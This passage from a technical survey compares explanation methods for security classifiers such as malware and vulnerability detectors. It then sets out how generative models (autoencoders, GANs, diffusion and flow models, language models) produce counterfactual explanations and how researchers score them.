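The table gives stability scores, robustness scores for a collection with 36 families (using the top five features), and the range of run times across all the data sets.

| Method | Stability | Similarity within families | Similarity between families | Robustness | Seconds per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
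| LIME | about 0.85 | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 | 0.5–1.6 |
| SHAP | about 0.85 | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 | 0.1–4.5 |
| Anchors | below 0.6 | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 | 52–156 |
| LORE | below 0.6 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 | 71–216 |
| LEMNA | below 0.4 | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 2.1–2.6 |

LEMNA came last on all three properties. Of the ten features it listed, fewer than three were the same from one forest to the next. The forests had hardly changed, since their ten most informative features were nearly identical. Fan and colleagues attribute the instability to LEMNA's fitting algorithm, whose random starting values can lead to different components each time.

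LEMNA's results varied a good deal between families. Its robustness was 0.523 for the kuguo family, well above SHAP's 0.181 and Anchors' 0.303. For two other families, LEMNA's explanations were no more alike within the family than across families.

In the effectiveness test, LIME came first at both detecting malware and identifying malware families. Anchors came third on both tasks, roughly level with SHAP on detection and behind it on family identification. For 71% of the malicious apps in the smallest collection, LIME's explanations included the function that reads the subscriber number among the features that flipped the label. Anchors' explanations did so for 25% of the apps and LEMNA's for 3%.

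This test puts Anchors at a disadvantage because breaking an anchor's conditions may not change the label if the app's other suspicious features are enough to produce the same label. Robustness is also a doubtful measure for Anchors, since two apps from the same family can satisfy different but equally precise rules.

Run time is a more serious problem for Anchors on this kind of data, because each round of its search has up to 295 features to try. Anchors and LORE together needed nearly two months to explain all the apps. The anchors also grew longer when there were many possible labels, averaging 3 to 5 conditions for detecting malware but up to 18 for identifying families. Fan and colleagues conclude that neither Anchors nor LORE is suitable for malware analysis, though a two-minute wait for a rule could still be acceptable to an analyst with a single suspicious app.

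Repeating the tests with a neural network and two other kinds of classifier gave nearly the same ranking of explainers, so LEMNA's poor results were not limited to random forests.

### LEMNA as a baseline in 2026

LEMNA did better in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes XSEC, a classifier that produces an explanation with each prediction. XSEC compares selected features of the input with typical patterns it has learned for each class, and scores the features by how well they match. The baselines were LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and several white-box methods.

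They ran LEMNA on three of their five data sets. The other two have more than two classes, which they say LEMNA does not support, although the 2018 LEMNA paper describes fitting a separate mixture for each class. Stability here is the share of the top ten features that two runs had in common. The times are for the whole test set.

| Data and method | Stability | Sparsity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
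| PDF malware, LIME | 0.116 | 0.785 | 194 |
| PDF malware, SHAP | 0.170 | 0.942 | 402 |
| PDF malware, LEMNA | 0.381 | 0.970 | 2,297 |
| Phishing websites, LIME | 0.559 | 0.704 | 18 |
| Phishing websites, SHAP | 0.771 | 0.901 | 43 |
| Phishing websites, LEMNA | 0.704 | 0.935 | 517 |
| Network intrusion, LIME | 0.419 | 0.741 | 40 |
| Network intrusion, SHAP | 0.532 | 0.886 | 294 |
| Network intrusion, LEMNA | 0.740 | 0.893 | 1,061 |

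LEMNA was more stable than LIME on all three data sets, but more than half of its top ten features for a PDF file still changed from one run to the next. The white-box methods gave the same features every time. LEMNA's explanations were the sparsest of any method in the comparison, but it was 12 to 28 times slower than LIME.

The PDF results contradict those of 2019, when LIME was sparser and more stable than LEMNA on the same number of PDF features. The form of the data may explain the difference. Warnecke and colleagues turned each feature into a 0 or a 1, while Shreekumar and colleagues rescaled each feature to have a mean of zero. An explainer that sets a rescaled feature to zero gives it an average value instead of removing it. Shreekumar and colleagues also used published code for the baselines where they could, so they may have run a different version of LEMNA.

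Sparsity and stability are only useful if the explanation is faithful to the classifier. Shreekumar and colleagues measured fidelity with the 2018 deduction, augmentation and synthetic tests. They report that XSEC consistently beat LIME and SHAP, and that LEMNA's fidelity was generally lower than XSEC's. They show the results as curves and do not rank LEMNA against LIME.

xNIDS, a newer method by Wei and colleagues, took about 7,200 seconds on the network intrusion data, nearly seven times as long as LEMNA. XSEC took less than 5 seconds, but it only explains its own predictions, so an organisation would have to replace its existing detector to use it, and might lose some accuracy. On PDF files, XSEC was 98.95% accurate, compared with 99.85% for an ordinary neural network.

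### Faithful explanations can miss the vulnerability

An analyst who gets a warning about a piece of code wants to know which lines to fix. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten explainers, including LIME and SHAP but not LEMNA, can find those lines. The code came from a standard set of test programs and real open-source projects.

They measured fidelity as the drop in the detector's probability of "vulnerable" when they altered the tokens an explainer had selected. They measured coverage as the share of tokens in the lines changed by the official fix that the explainer had selected. The table shows the results for three detectors when each explainer selected seven tokens. The last column gives the coverage an explainer would have had if all seven tokens had been in those lines.

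| Code and detector | Fidelity, LIME | Fidelity, SHAP | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, SHAP | Coverage, random | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test programs, TokenLSTM | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Test programs, SySeVR | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Test programs, VulDeePecker | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Real projects, TokenLSTM | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
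| Real projects, SySeVR | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Real projects, VulDeePecker | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

LIME had the higher fidelity in every row, but SHAP found more of the tokens that needed fixing. Neither came close to the highest possible coverage. For two of the detectors on real projects, LIME's coverage was no better than random, even though altering the tokens it selected lowered the detector's probability far more than altering random ones.

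The explainers did no better at finding the lines where a vulnerability takes effect. LIME did best on SySeVR, covering nearly twice as many of the tokens in those lines as random selection did, but less than half of what was possible.

Explainers for detectors that represent code as a graph had similar trouble. In one case from the data-transfer program curl, the official fix corrected a single off-by-one calculation. A detector correctly marked the function as vulnerable, but none of the five graph-based explainers highlighted the faulty line.

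The fault may lie with the detectors. Cheng and colleagues repaired some vulnerable functions by hand, differently from the official fixes, and the detectors still labelled many of them vulnerable. This suggests that the detectors had learned what the official fixes look like, along with other patterns in the text, rather than what makes code unsafe. An explanation that faithfully reflects such a detector will often highlight irrelevant code.

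The explanation can then still help the detector's developer. Warnecke and colleagues found that many of the tokens highlighted in explanations for VulDeePecker were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. They took this as a sign that the network had overfitted to its training data, and suggested cleaning the data and giving the network longer pieces of code.

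## How does a generative model produce a counterfactual?

DiCE checks its proposals against the classifier and the user's constraints, but not against real data. A generative model learns from real examples to produce new ones that resemble them. Generative counterfactual methods look for a change of label only among inputs that such a model can produce.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, give an invented example in which a bank refuses credit to a 22-year-old without a college degree. One explainer suggests cutting credit card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raising savings from 200 to 600. Another suggests raising monthly income from 2,500 to 10,000 dollars and paying off three of five other loans. Both changes flip the decision, but very few 22-year-olds without a degree earn 10,000 dollars a month. A generator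 that has learned how age, education and income go together would rarely produce such a profile.

### Searching the latent space

One kind of generator is the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a row of data into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder turns a code back into a row. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that deviate from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve. As a result, codes that are close together decode to similar rows, and the points between them mostly decode to plausible rows. The space of possible codes is called the latent space.

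Pawelczyk and colleagues call their method C-CHVAE. It splits a row into free features $x_F$ and immutable ones $x_I$, such as age. In its basic form, the autoencoder learns by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(h\mid x_F,x_I)}\bigl[\log p(x_F\mid h,x_I)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(h\mid x_F,x_I)\,\|\,p(h\mid x_I)\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the code, $q$ the encoder and $p(x_F\mid h,x_I)$ the decoder. The first term measures reconstruction, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the codes of a row and the simple distribution. The full version replaces the single bell curve with a mixture of several, which groups similar rows together.

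The decoder uses a different probability distribution for each type of feature. It can use a Poisson distribution for the number of loans, a log-normal one for income, and a list of probabilities for a category such as occupation. The number of loans therefore can't become negative, and an occupation is always one of the existing categories.

The search for a counterfactual needs only the classifier's predictions:

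1. Encode the input to get its code $\hat h$.
2. Draw random codes from a thin shell around $\hat h$.
3. Decode each of them into new free features and combine these with the original immutable ones.
4. Send the resulting rows to the classifier.
5. If any of them gets a different label, return the one whose code is closest to $\hat h$.
6. Otherwise move the shell outwards and repeat. If the search leaves the range of the training codes, report that no counterfactual fits the data.

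Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the effect with three clusters of points and a classifier that labels a point positive whenever its second coordinate is above 6. A search in the original coordinates moves a point from the lower right cluster straight up, into a corner with no data. C-CHVAE changes both coordinates, and its counterfactuals mostly fall inside a cluster.

When distance is measured between codes, the user doesn't have to decide how a change of occupation compares with a change of income. But a small step in the latent space can change many features at once, so the result may be harder to act on than a DiCE counterfactual that changes two features.

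The immutable features, such as age, stay fixed, and the decoder also receives them as inputs, so the values it proposes for the free features should suit a person of that age. But anyone who wants to fix a different set of features has to train a new autoencoder.

Decoding $\hat h$ unchanged returns the original row with small errors, so some differences between an input and its counterfactual may be reconstruction errors unrelated to the classifier. A user can check for this by also comparing the counterfactual with the decoded original.

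### Paths to typical members of a class

C-CHVAE's autoencoder ignores the classifier's labels, so its latent space gives the search no direction. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) builds the labels into the latent space. The classifier first labels the training data. The autoencoder then learns a latent space of bell-shaped clusters, with a separate set for each predicted label (five clusters per label in the main tests).

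The training loss has three parts. One measures reconstruction error, one keeps the codes near the centre of their cluster, and one encourages the model to use all of a label's clusters. After training, the centre of each cluster should decode to a typical member of its class. For handwritten sevens, the three centres decoded to different ways of writing the digit, one with a dash through the stem.

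Explaining a prediction then takes no optimisation. The method, LAPACE, encodes the input and draws a straight line from its code to each centre $m_k$ of the target class:

$$h_\tau=(1-\tau)\,E(x)+\tau\,m_k,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1,$$

where $E$ is the encoder. It decodes points along each line and asks the classifier to label them. The first point with the target label is a counterfactual near the input, and later points are more typical of the target class. On the way from a 5 to a 7, the images changed gradually, and some of the intermediate ones looked like a 9 or a 3. From about $\tau=0.7$ the digit was likely to count as a 7.

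All inputs with the same target label share the same end points, so a small change to the input cannot change the last counterfactual on a path. Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage. It also means that two very different refused applicants receive the same five end points, and only the earlier points are tailored to the person.

For categorical features, the decoder gives each category a number between 0 and 1 and rounds it. Because it rounds each number separately, rounding alone doesn't prevent a row from having two occupations, or none.

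Users can add constraints, for example that income must not exceed a certain value. Each constraint is a function $g$ that is at most zero when the row obeys it. If a decoded point breaks a constraint, LAPACE moves its code a little by gradient descent,

$$h_\tau\leftarrow h_\tau-\eta\,\nabla_h\,g\bigl(G(h_\tau)\bigr),$$

where $G$ is the decoder and $\eta$ a small step size, and repeats this until the constraint holds or it reaches a maximum number of corrections. The gradient passes through the decoder and not the classifier, so this is still a black-box method. The same procedure removed the dash from the counterfactual sevens.

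The method depends on how well the autoencoder has learned the data. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training random forests to predict the original classifier's labels, some on rows generated by the autoencoder and others on real rows. On wine data, which have only numerical features, accuracy was 87.4% with generated rows and 89.7% with real ones when the original classifier was a random forest. On the Adult census data, which have seven categorical features, it was 81.1% with generated rows and 93.8% with real ones. The decoded cluster centres still got the right label in every case, but training doesn't guarantee this, so users have to check it for each new model.

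### A network that outputs the change

Both autoencoder methods run a new search for each input. CounteRGAN (Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to output the required change directly. It is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator produces artificial examples, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

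CounteRGAN's generator takes the input $x$ and returns a residual $G(x)$, the amount to add to each feature. The counterfactual is $x+G(x)$. Training uses the expression

$$\mathbb{E}\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}\log\bigl(1-D(x+G(x))\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\log\bigl(1-f_{y'}(x+G(x))\bigr)+\mathrm{Reg}(G(x)),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that an example is real and $f_{y'}$ is the classifier's probability for the target label. The discriminator tries to make the expression large and the generator tries to make it small. The first two terms push the counterfactuals to look real, the third pushes them towards the target label, and the last penalises large changes. Without the third term, the generator could simply return zero, because the input already looks real.

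The residual also prevents a common failure called mode collapse, in which a generator gives nearly the same output whatever the input. When Nemirovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary generator to turn handwritten digits into fours, it produced the same four every time.

The third term requires the classifier's gradients. For classifiers that don't provide them, a black-box version drops this term and changes the first one to

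$$\frac{\sum_i f_{y'}(x_i)\log D(x_i)}{\sum_i f_{y'}(x_i)}.$$

The discriminator's loss now weights each real example by $f_{y'}(x)$, the classifier's score for the target class, so the discriminator learns to favor examples that are both realistic and in the target class. The classifier scores each training example once and doesn't need to score the generated ones. Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator and a flexible enough generator, the counterfactuals follow a distribution proportional to $f_{y'}(x)\,p_{\text{data}}(x)$.

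This result does not guarantee validity. Suppose the classifier gives half of all real inputs a target probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The ideal generator would then draw 10% of its counterfactuals from the second half, and the classifier would not give these the target label. The proof also leaves out the penalty on large changes, which is the only term in the black-box version that keeps a counterfactual close to its input.

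Once trained, the generator produces a counterfactual in a single pass, which takes milliseconds. This pass doesn't run the classifier, so the user should check that the classifier gives the counterfactual the target label. Each generator is specific to one classifier and one target label.

CounteRGAN treats categories as numbers and rounds them afterwards. It generates changes to all features, then cancels any changes to immutable ones. In a test on diabetes data, Nemirovsky and colleagues cancelled changes to age, number of pregnancies and family history. The generator produced the remaining changes to work together with the cancelled ones, so the final row may be less realistic or fail to flip the label.

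A realistic counterfactual may still require changes that the person concerned cannot make. In data on rearrests, CounteRGAN raised a 24-year-old defendant's predicted probability of not reoffending from 0.36 to 0.71 by adding six years to his age and removing two of his three prior offences. A person with that age and record could well exist, but the defendant cannot make either change through his own actions.

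Another way to handle immutable features is to search over the original features, where a mask can hold some of them fixed. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) does this and uses the latent space only to estimate how typical a candidate is of the target class. However, the encoder is also part of the classifier, so an organisation would have to replace its existing classifier to use the method, as with XSEC.

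### Guiding a diffusion model towards another label

Searching for a counterfactual is harder with images because many image classifiers change their label when thousands of pixels change by amounts too small to see. Such an adversarial example is valid and very close to the original, but a person looking at it learns nothing about the classifier. A generator helps because it reproduces shapes and textures more readily than such faint noise.

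Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Training starts with a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so noise gradually replaces the image. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. The model creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. For a counterfactual, it starts instead from a partly noisy version of the original that still has its broad layout.

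At each step, the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta$. Classifier guidance shifts this mean towards the target label. The reason it works is Bayes' rule, which gives

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y')=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(y'\mid x_t).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, the direction towards realistic images. The classifier's gradient supplies the second.

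An ordinary classifier has never seen noisy images, however, and its gradients on them mean little. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore show the classifier an estimate of the clean image, which comes from subtracting the predicted noise:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

They also add a second force that pulls the image back towards the original $x$. With $g_c=\nabla_{x_t}\log f_{y'}(\hat x_0)$ for the classifier and $g_d=\nabla_{x_t}\|x-\hat x_0\|_1$ for the distance, the shifted mean is

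$$\mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\|\mu_\theta\|\left(C_c\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|}-C_d\,\frac{g_d}{\|g_d\|}\right).$$

Dividing each gradient by its length means that only $C_c$ and $C_d$ set the balance between changing the label and staying close to the original image. Augustin and colleagues could therefore use the same values, 0.1 and 0.15, for different images and classifiers. Their method, DVCE, starts halfway through a 200-step process.

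For ordinary classifiers, this guidance still produced hardly any visible change, as in an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues solved this with a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, whose gradients correspond better to visible features. DVCE uses this robust classifier's gradient. If the angle between it and the gradient of the classifier being explained is greater than $\alpha$, DVCE rotates the robust gradient toward the other until the angle is $\alpha$. As long as $\alpha$ is below 90°, a small step in the resulting direction still raises the probability that the classifier being explained assigns to the target class.

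Much of the resulting image may then come from the robust classifier rather than the one being explained. After the turn, the direction combines the explained classifier's gradient, weighted by $\cos\alpha$, with part of the robust classifier's gradient, weighted by $\sin\alpha$. At 30°, for example, the weights are 0.87 and 0.5. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested DVCE on a random classifier, whose gradients contain no information about the target class. The robust classifier still supplied meaningful directions, which could make the random classifier appear to have learned something. But without the robust classifier, DVCE tended to produce adversarial examples for ordinary classifiers.

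### Filtering the gradient

Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE) needs no second classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start from an ordinary adversarial attack, which follows the classifier's gradient to change the pixels. But before the classifier sees the altered image $x'$, a filter $F_\tau$ adds noise to it up to level $\tau$ and lets a diffusion model remove the noise again. The attack minimises

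$$L\bigl(f(F_\tau(x')),\,y'\bigr)+\lambda\,d(x',x),$$

where $L$ is small when the classifier gives the target label.

The filter removes most of the faint pixel noise that an attack would normally exploit, so the attack has to lower the loss through changes that survive the filter, such as a different mouth shape. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory and computation, so ACE uses few steps. For small face images, Jeanneret and colleagues used 5 denoising steps in each of the attack's 50 rounds.

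The diffusion model can also alter parts of the picture that don't matter, such as the hair when the target is a smile. ACE's second stage therefore compares the result with the original and marks the regions that changed most. It then runs the denoising again, keeping the original image outside those regions and blending the edited parts into it.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier can have small, meaningless irregularities even among realistic images. A search for the smallest change may find one of these and present it as typical of the model. Their method trains a smoother copy of the classifier, follows the copy's gradients through a diffusion model, and checks the label with the original classifier. To get several different explanations, it blocks changes it has already used. If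 one counterfactual removes a bow tie, the next has to keep the bow tie and might remove a hat instead.

Bender and colleagues also argue that an ugly counterfactual that correctly shows what the classifier uses is more valuable than a beautiful one that doesn't. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes another way to produce visible changes without a robust classifier. The method first uses a visual explanation to find the region that matters, then limits the classifier's gradient to that region and combines it with a diffusion model that works on compressed images.

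### Diffusion for tables

Guidance relies on small steps along a gradient, but a category such as marital status can't change by a small amount. Trying every combination of categories would take too many queries, because ten features with five categories each have almost ten million combinations.

Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, replace each category with a soft version during the search. A person might temporarily be 70% married, 20% single and 10% divorced. The soft values come from the Gumbel-softmax formula,

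$$\tilde x_i=\frac{\exp\bigl((\log\pi_i+g_i)/T\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl((\log\pi_j+g_j)/T\bigr)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the model's probability for category $i$, $g_i$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. At a high temperature the values are spread over several categories. As $T$ approaches zero, one of them approaches 1 and the rest approach 0.

The classifier's gradient now has something to act on. At each denoising step, the method, called TDCE, adds the gradient to the logarithms of the category probabilities, so category $i$ gets the score

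$$\log\pi_i+\lambda\,\frac{\partial\log f_{y'}}{\partial\tilde x_i}.$$

Suppose the diffusion model gives "renting" a probability of 0.8 and "owning a home" 0.2. If the gradient term adds 2 to the score for owning and nothing to the score for renting, the probability of owning rises to about 0.65. If the diffusion model had given owning a probability of only 0.001, for instance because the applicant is 18, adding the same 2 would raise it to less than 0.01. The final row takes the category with the highest value.

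A low temperature makes the soft values more like real categories, but it also makes the gradients erratic or causes them to vanish. Zhang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, stopping above zero. For numerical features, TDCE follows DVCE's formula.

TDCE handles immutable features better than CounteRGAN, which cancels changes to them. At each step, TDCE replaces these features with their original values plus as much noise as the rest of the row has, so the diffusion model can adjust the other features to fit them throughout the process. At the end, TDCE restores the exact original values.

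TDCE needs a classifier with gradients, so it doesn't work on random forests. Zhang and colleagues designed it mainly for categorical features, but the four data sets they used had only one to three such features each. Those tests provide little evidence of how it would handle a table with dozens.

### LeapFactual: removing one class and adding another

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without gradients, for two reasons. A gradient that passes through both a classifier and a generator can shrink to almost nothing before the label changes, which leaves the search stuck. Some classifiers also have no gradients, such as a group of volunteers who sort pictures of galaxies.

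LeapFactual uses flow matching, a way of training a network to move points from one distribution to another. Think of a current in water: the network learns the direction and speed at each place, and a point drifts along with it. Here the points are codes from an existing autoencoder or image generator. Training draws random noise $h_0$, the code $h_1$ of a real example, and a time $t$ between 0 and 1. The network $v$ sees a point near the straight line between them, $h_t\approx(1-t)h_0+th_1$, together with the label $y$ that the classifier gives the example. It learns to predict the direction from noise to code by minimising

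$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|v(t,h_t,y)-(h_1-h_0)\bigr\|^2.$$

The trained flow can run in both directions. Running it backwards from a code, with the input's current label, removes the class information and leaves the rest, which for a handwritten digit is the style, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes. Cao and colleagues call this lifting. Landing then runs the flow forwards with the target label to put in the new class, so a 9 becomes a 7 in the same handwriting.

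One complete lift and landing would replace all the class information and could make a larger change than necessary. LeapFactual therefore takes many small leaps, each of which replaces a fraction of the old class information with the new, and the classifier labels the result after each leap. Once the classifier gives the target label, lifting and landing use the same label and cancel out, so the code stops changing.

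Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on images of faces, using only the labels from an image classifier in place of human judgments. They trained the flow on 20,000 generated faces that the classifier had labelled as smiling or not. After 5 leaps, 70.6% of the test images had the target label, and after 20 leaps, 99.3% did. More leaps also moved the images further from the originals.

An optional second stage continues past the classifier's boundary. Its landing step is slightly larger than its lifting step (1.025 against 1 in the galaxy tests), so each leap adds more of the target class than it removes. The aim is to reach an example that truly belongs to the class, not just one on the right side of a faulty boundary. This makes the result less useful for finding the smallest change the classifier requires. The flow learned the classes from the classifier's labels, so it moves towards what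 the classifier usually labels a 7. That is a true 7 only if the classifier is mostly right.

### Changing a named concept

With the image methods described so far, viewers must describe what changed themselves. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-VCE, a method that makes the change explicit. It adds a layer in the middle of the diffusion network that estimates a list of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young". The rest of the network uses this list to predict the noise.

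To produce a counterfactual, the user switches a concept on or off. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the altered list $k'$ and once with the concepts it estimates itself, written $\varnothing$. C-VCE then exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon^{(w)}=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,k')-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing).$$

Oueslati and colleagues used $w=3$ for their main results. They confine the change to part of the image with a mask $M$, which is 1 where a classifier's gradient for the concept is large and 0 elsewhere:

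$$\hat\epsilon=M\odot\epsilon^{(w)}+(1-M)\odot\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The fraction is the noise separating $x_t$ from the original image $x$, so removing it leads back to the original. C-VCE recalculates the mask at every step, whereas ACE needs a separate second stage for this.

In C-VCE, the user chooses the concept, and the classifier only helps decide where the image changes. The method therefore can't reveal that a classifier relies on something missing from the concept list, such as the background. Its training data also need labels for every concept.

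One test of C-VCE shows how a generator can hide a classifier's behaviour. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to pictures of women, a combination that is rare in the training data. C-VCE changed the label for only 1.3% of the images, compared with 75% for a version of DVCE, which added unconvincing beards. They regard C-VCE's result as respect for the data, but it leaves almost no counterfactuals to examine for someone who wants to know how the classifier treats bearded women.

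### Editing text with a language model

The smallest possible edit to a text changes a word or part of one, and most random replacements produce nonsense. A language model can suggest edits that still read naturally. There are two main ways to use a language model for this.

The first method is prompting. The explainer gives a language model the text, its current label and the target label, and asks for a rewrite that changes as few words as possible. It runs the classifier on each rewrite and asks for another attempt until the label flips. It can then ask for versions with fewer changes, and it keeps the rewrite closest to the original that still flips the label. For "This movie is not bad", an obvious candidate is "This movie is bad".

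The second way is to train a language model as an editor. The model learns to fill in missing words in texts that have the classifier's label in front. To explain a prediction, the explainer puts the target label in front instead and blanks out the words that matter most, according to the classifier's gradients or a method such as LIME. The editor then fills the blanks with words that suit the target label. The explainer looks for the fewest blanks needed to change the classifier's prediction.

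A prompted model writes a negative review without using the classifier, which only accepts or rejects the result. If the classifier relies on a director's name, nothing leads the prompted model to change that name, so the explanation will look sensible but miss the classifier's reliance on it. An editor trained on the classifier's labels could learn that the name is associated with one label, provided the name appears often enough in the training texts.

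### Data, access and retraining

| Method | Data for training | Access to the classifier | New training for a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE | Rows | Queries | None |
| LAPACE | Rows with the classifier's labels | Queries | The autoencoder |
| CounteRGAN | Inputs, with the classifier's scores in the black-box version | Gradients, or queries in the black-box version | The generator, for each target label |
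| DVCE | Images, and a robust classifier for the same classes | Gradients | None |
| ACE | Images | Gradients | None |
| TDCE | Rows | Gradients | None |
| LeapFactual | Inputs with the classifier's labels | Queries | The flow, but not the generator |
| C-VCE | Images with concept labels | Gradients, for the mask | None, unless the concepts change |
| Prompted language model | None | Queries | None |
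| Trained text editor | Texts with the classifier's labels | Queries, sometimes gradients | The editor |

LAPACE and LeapFactual treat the classifier as a black box, but it has to label the whole training set before they can be trained. If a bank updates its credit model every month, it has to repeat the labelling and the training every month. C-CHVAE and the diffusion methods that follow gradients avoid this because their generative models depend only on the data.

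All of these methods except the prompted language model also need a good sample of the kind of data the classifier handles. CounteRGAN's smallest training set had about 600 patients, and TDCE's ranged from about 5,500 to 48,000 rows. A bank or an antivirus company has such data, but a refused applicant with access only to the bank's website would have to rely on the bank to produce the counterfactual.

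## Do generative counterfactuals improve on DiCE?

On tabular data, generative methods usually return counterfactuals that look more like real data than DiCE's. In some tests they also stay closer to the original input, but DiCE tends to change fewer features. The size of the advantage depends heavily on how researchers measure plausibility, and some of their measures favour the methods they are testing.

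### How researchers score counterfactuals

Validity is easy to check but is a weak measure of a counterfactual's quality. An explainer that gave every refused applicant the same approved applicant as a counterfactual would score 100% on validity, and so would one that returned adversarial examples.

Validity figures also vary with the set-up. When Zhang and colleagues tested TDCE against other methods, only 61% of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals on the Adult census data were valid. Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025), in *DiCoFlex*, report 100% for C-CHVAE on the same data, but they generated up to 100 counterfactuals for each input and picked ten valid ones, which nearly guarantees that figure.

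Plausibility is harder to measure. A common score is the local outlier factor,

$$\mathrm{LOF}(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(c)}\frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(c)},$$

where $N_k(c)$ contains the $k$ real rows nearest to the counterfactual $c$, and $\rho$ is the local density, which is high when a point's neighbours are close to it. A value near 1 means that $c$ is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. A much higher value means that $c$ is isolated.

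Other researchers train a density model on the data and report the log density it assigns to the counterfactual. TDCE's tests use autoencoders instead:

$$\mathrm{IM1}(c)=\frac{\|c-A_t(c)\|^2}{\|c-A_o(c)\|^2+\epsilon}.$$

$A_t$ is an autoencoder trained only on the target class, $A_o$ is one trained only on the original class, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low score means that $A_t$ reconstructs the counterfactual better than $A_o$ does, which suggests that the counterfactual resembles the target class.

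A method can do well on such a score because its training objective is similar to the score. DiCoFlex learns to imitate the input's nearest neighbours in the target class and is tested with LOF, which also depends on nearest neighbours. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) trains a generator to maximise a density model's score, so a high score from the same kind of model would be weak evidence that its counterfactuals are realistic.

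Higher density is not always better, either. In their work on a Gaussian process autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues found that giving density more weight in the search pulled the counterfactuals closer together. On loan data, the counterfactuals matched the real data's distribution best at a weight of about 0.4, and the match got worse at higher weights.

Sparsity is usually the share of features that a counterfactual changes, so a lower figure is better. Decoders rarely reproduce a number exactly, so researchers may ignore small differences. In the DiCoFlex tests, a numerical feature counts as changed only if it moves by more than 5% of its range.

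Papers define diversity in several incompatible ways. DiCE's determinant and the average distance that Jiang and colleagues use both compare counterfactuals for one input. TDCE's score is the average distance between counterfactuals for different inputs, so a method could score well while giving each person only one option. DiCoFlex's tests use hypervolume, which measures how widely a set of counterfactuals covers the possible trade-offs between objectives, not whether it offers a person several different things to change.

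### Tests on tables

In 2021, Pawelczyk and colleagues released CARLA, a Python library that brought together counterfactual methods, data sets and measures. It made comparisons much easier, but it did not make every study use the same classifiers, data preparation or constraints, so results from different papers could still conflict. Later papers, including the one on TDCE, took their baselines from CARLA.

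The most detailed figures for DiCE come from the 2025 DiCoFlex tests. DiCoFlex uses a normalizing flow, a generative model that calculates the exact density of any row. The table covers four data sets, on income, bank marketing, credit default and financial distress. Distance includes only the numerical features. The outlier score is the logarithm of LOF, so 0 is typical of real data. Diversity is the only measure for which higher is better.

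| Data and method | Distance | Numerical features changed | Categorical features changed | Outlier score | Diversity (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, DiCoFlex | 0.581 | 49.8% | 51.5% | 2.156 | 2.036 |
| Adult, C-CHVAE | 0.616 | 58.2% | 30.2% | 2.176 | 1.571 |
| Adult, DiCE | 5.096 | 58.2% | 55.7% | 3.815 | 0.681 |
| Bank marketing, DiCoFlex | 0.717 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 0.276 | 3.808 |
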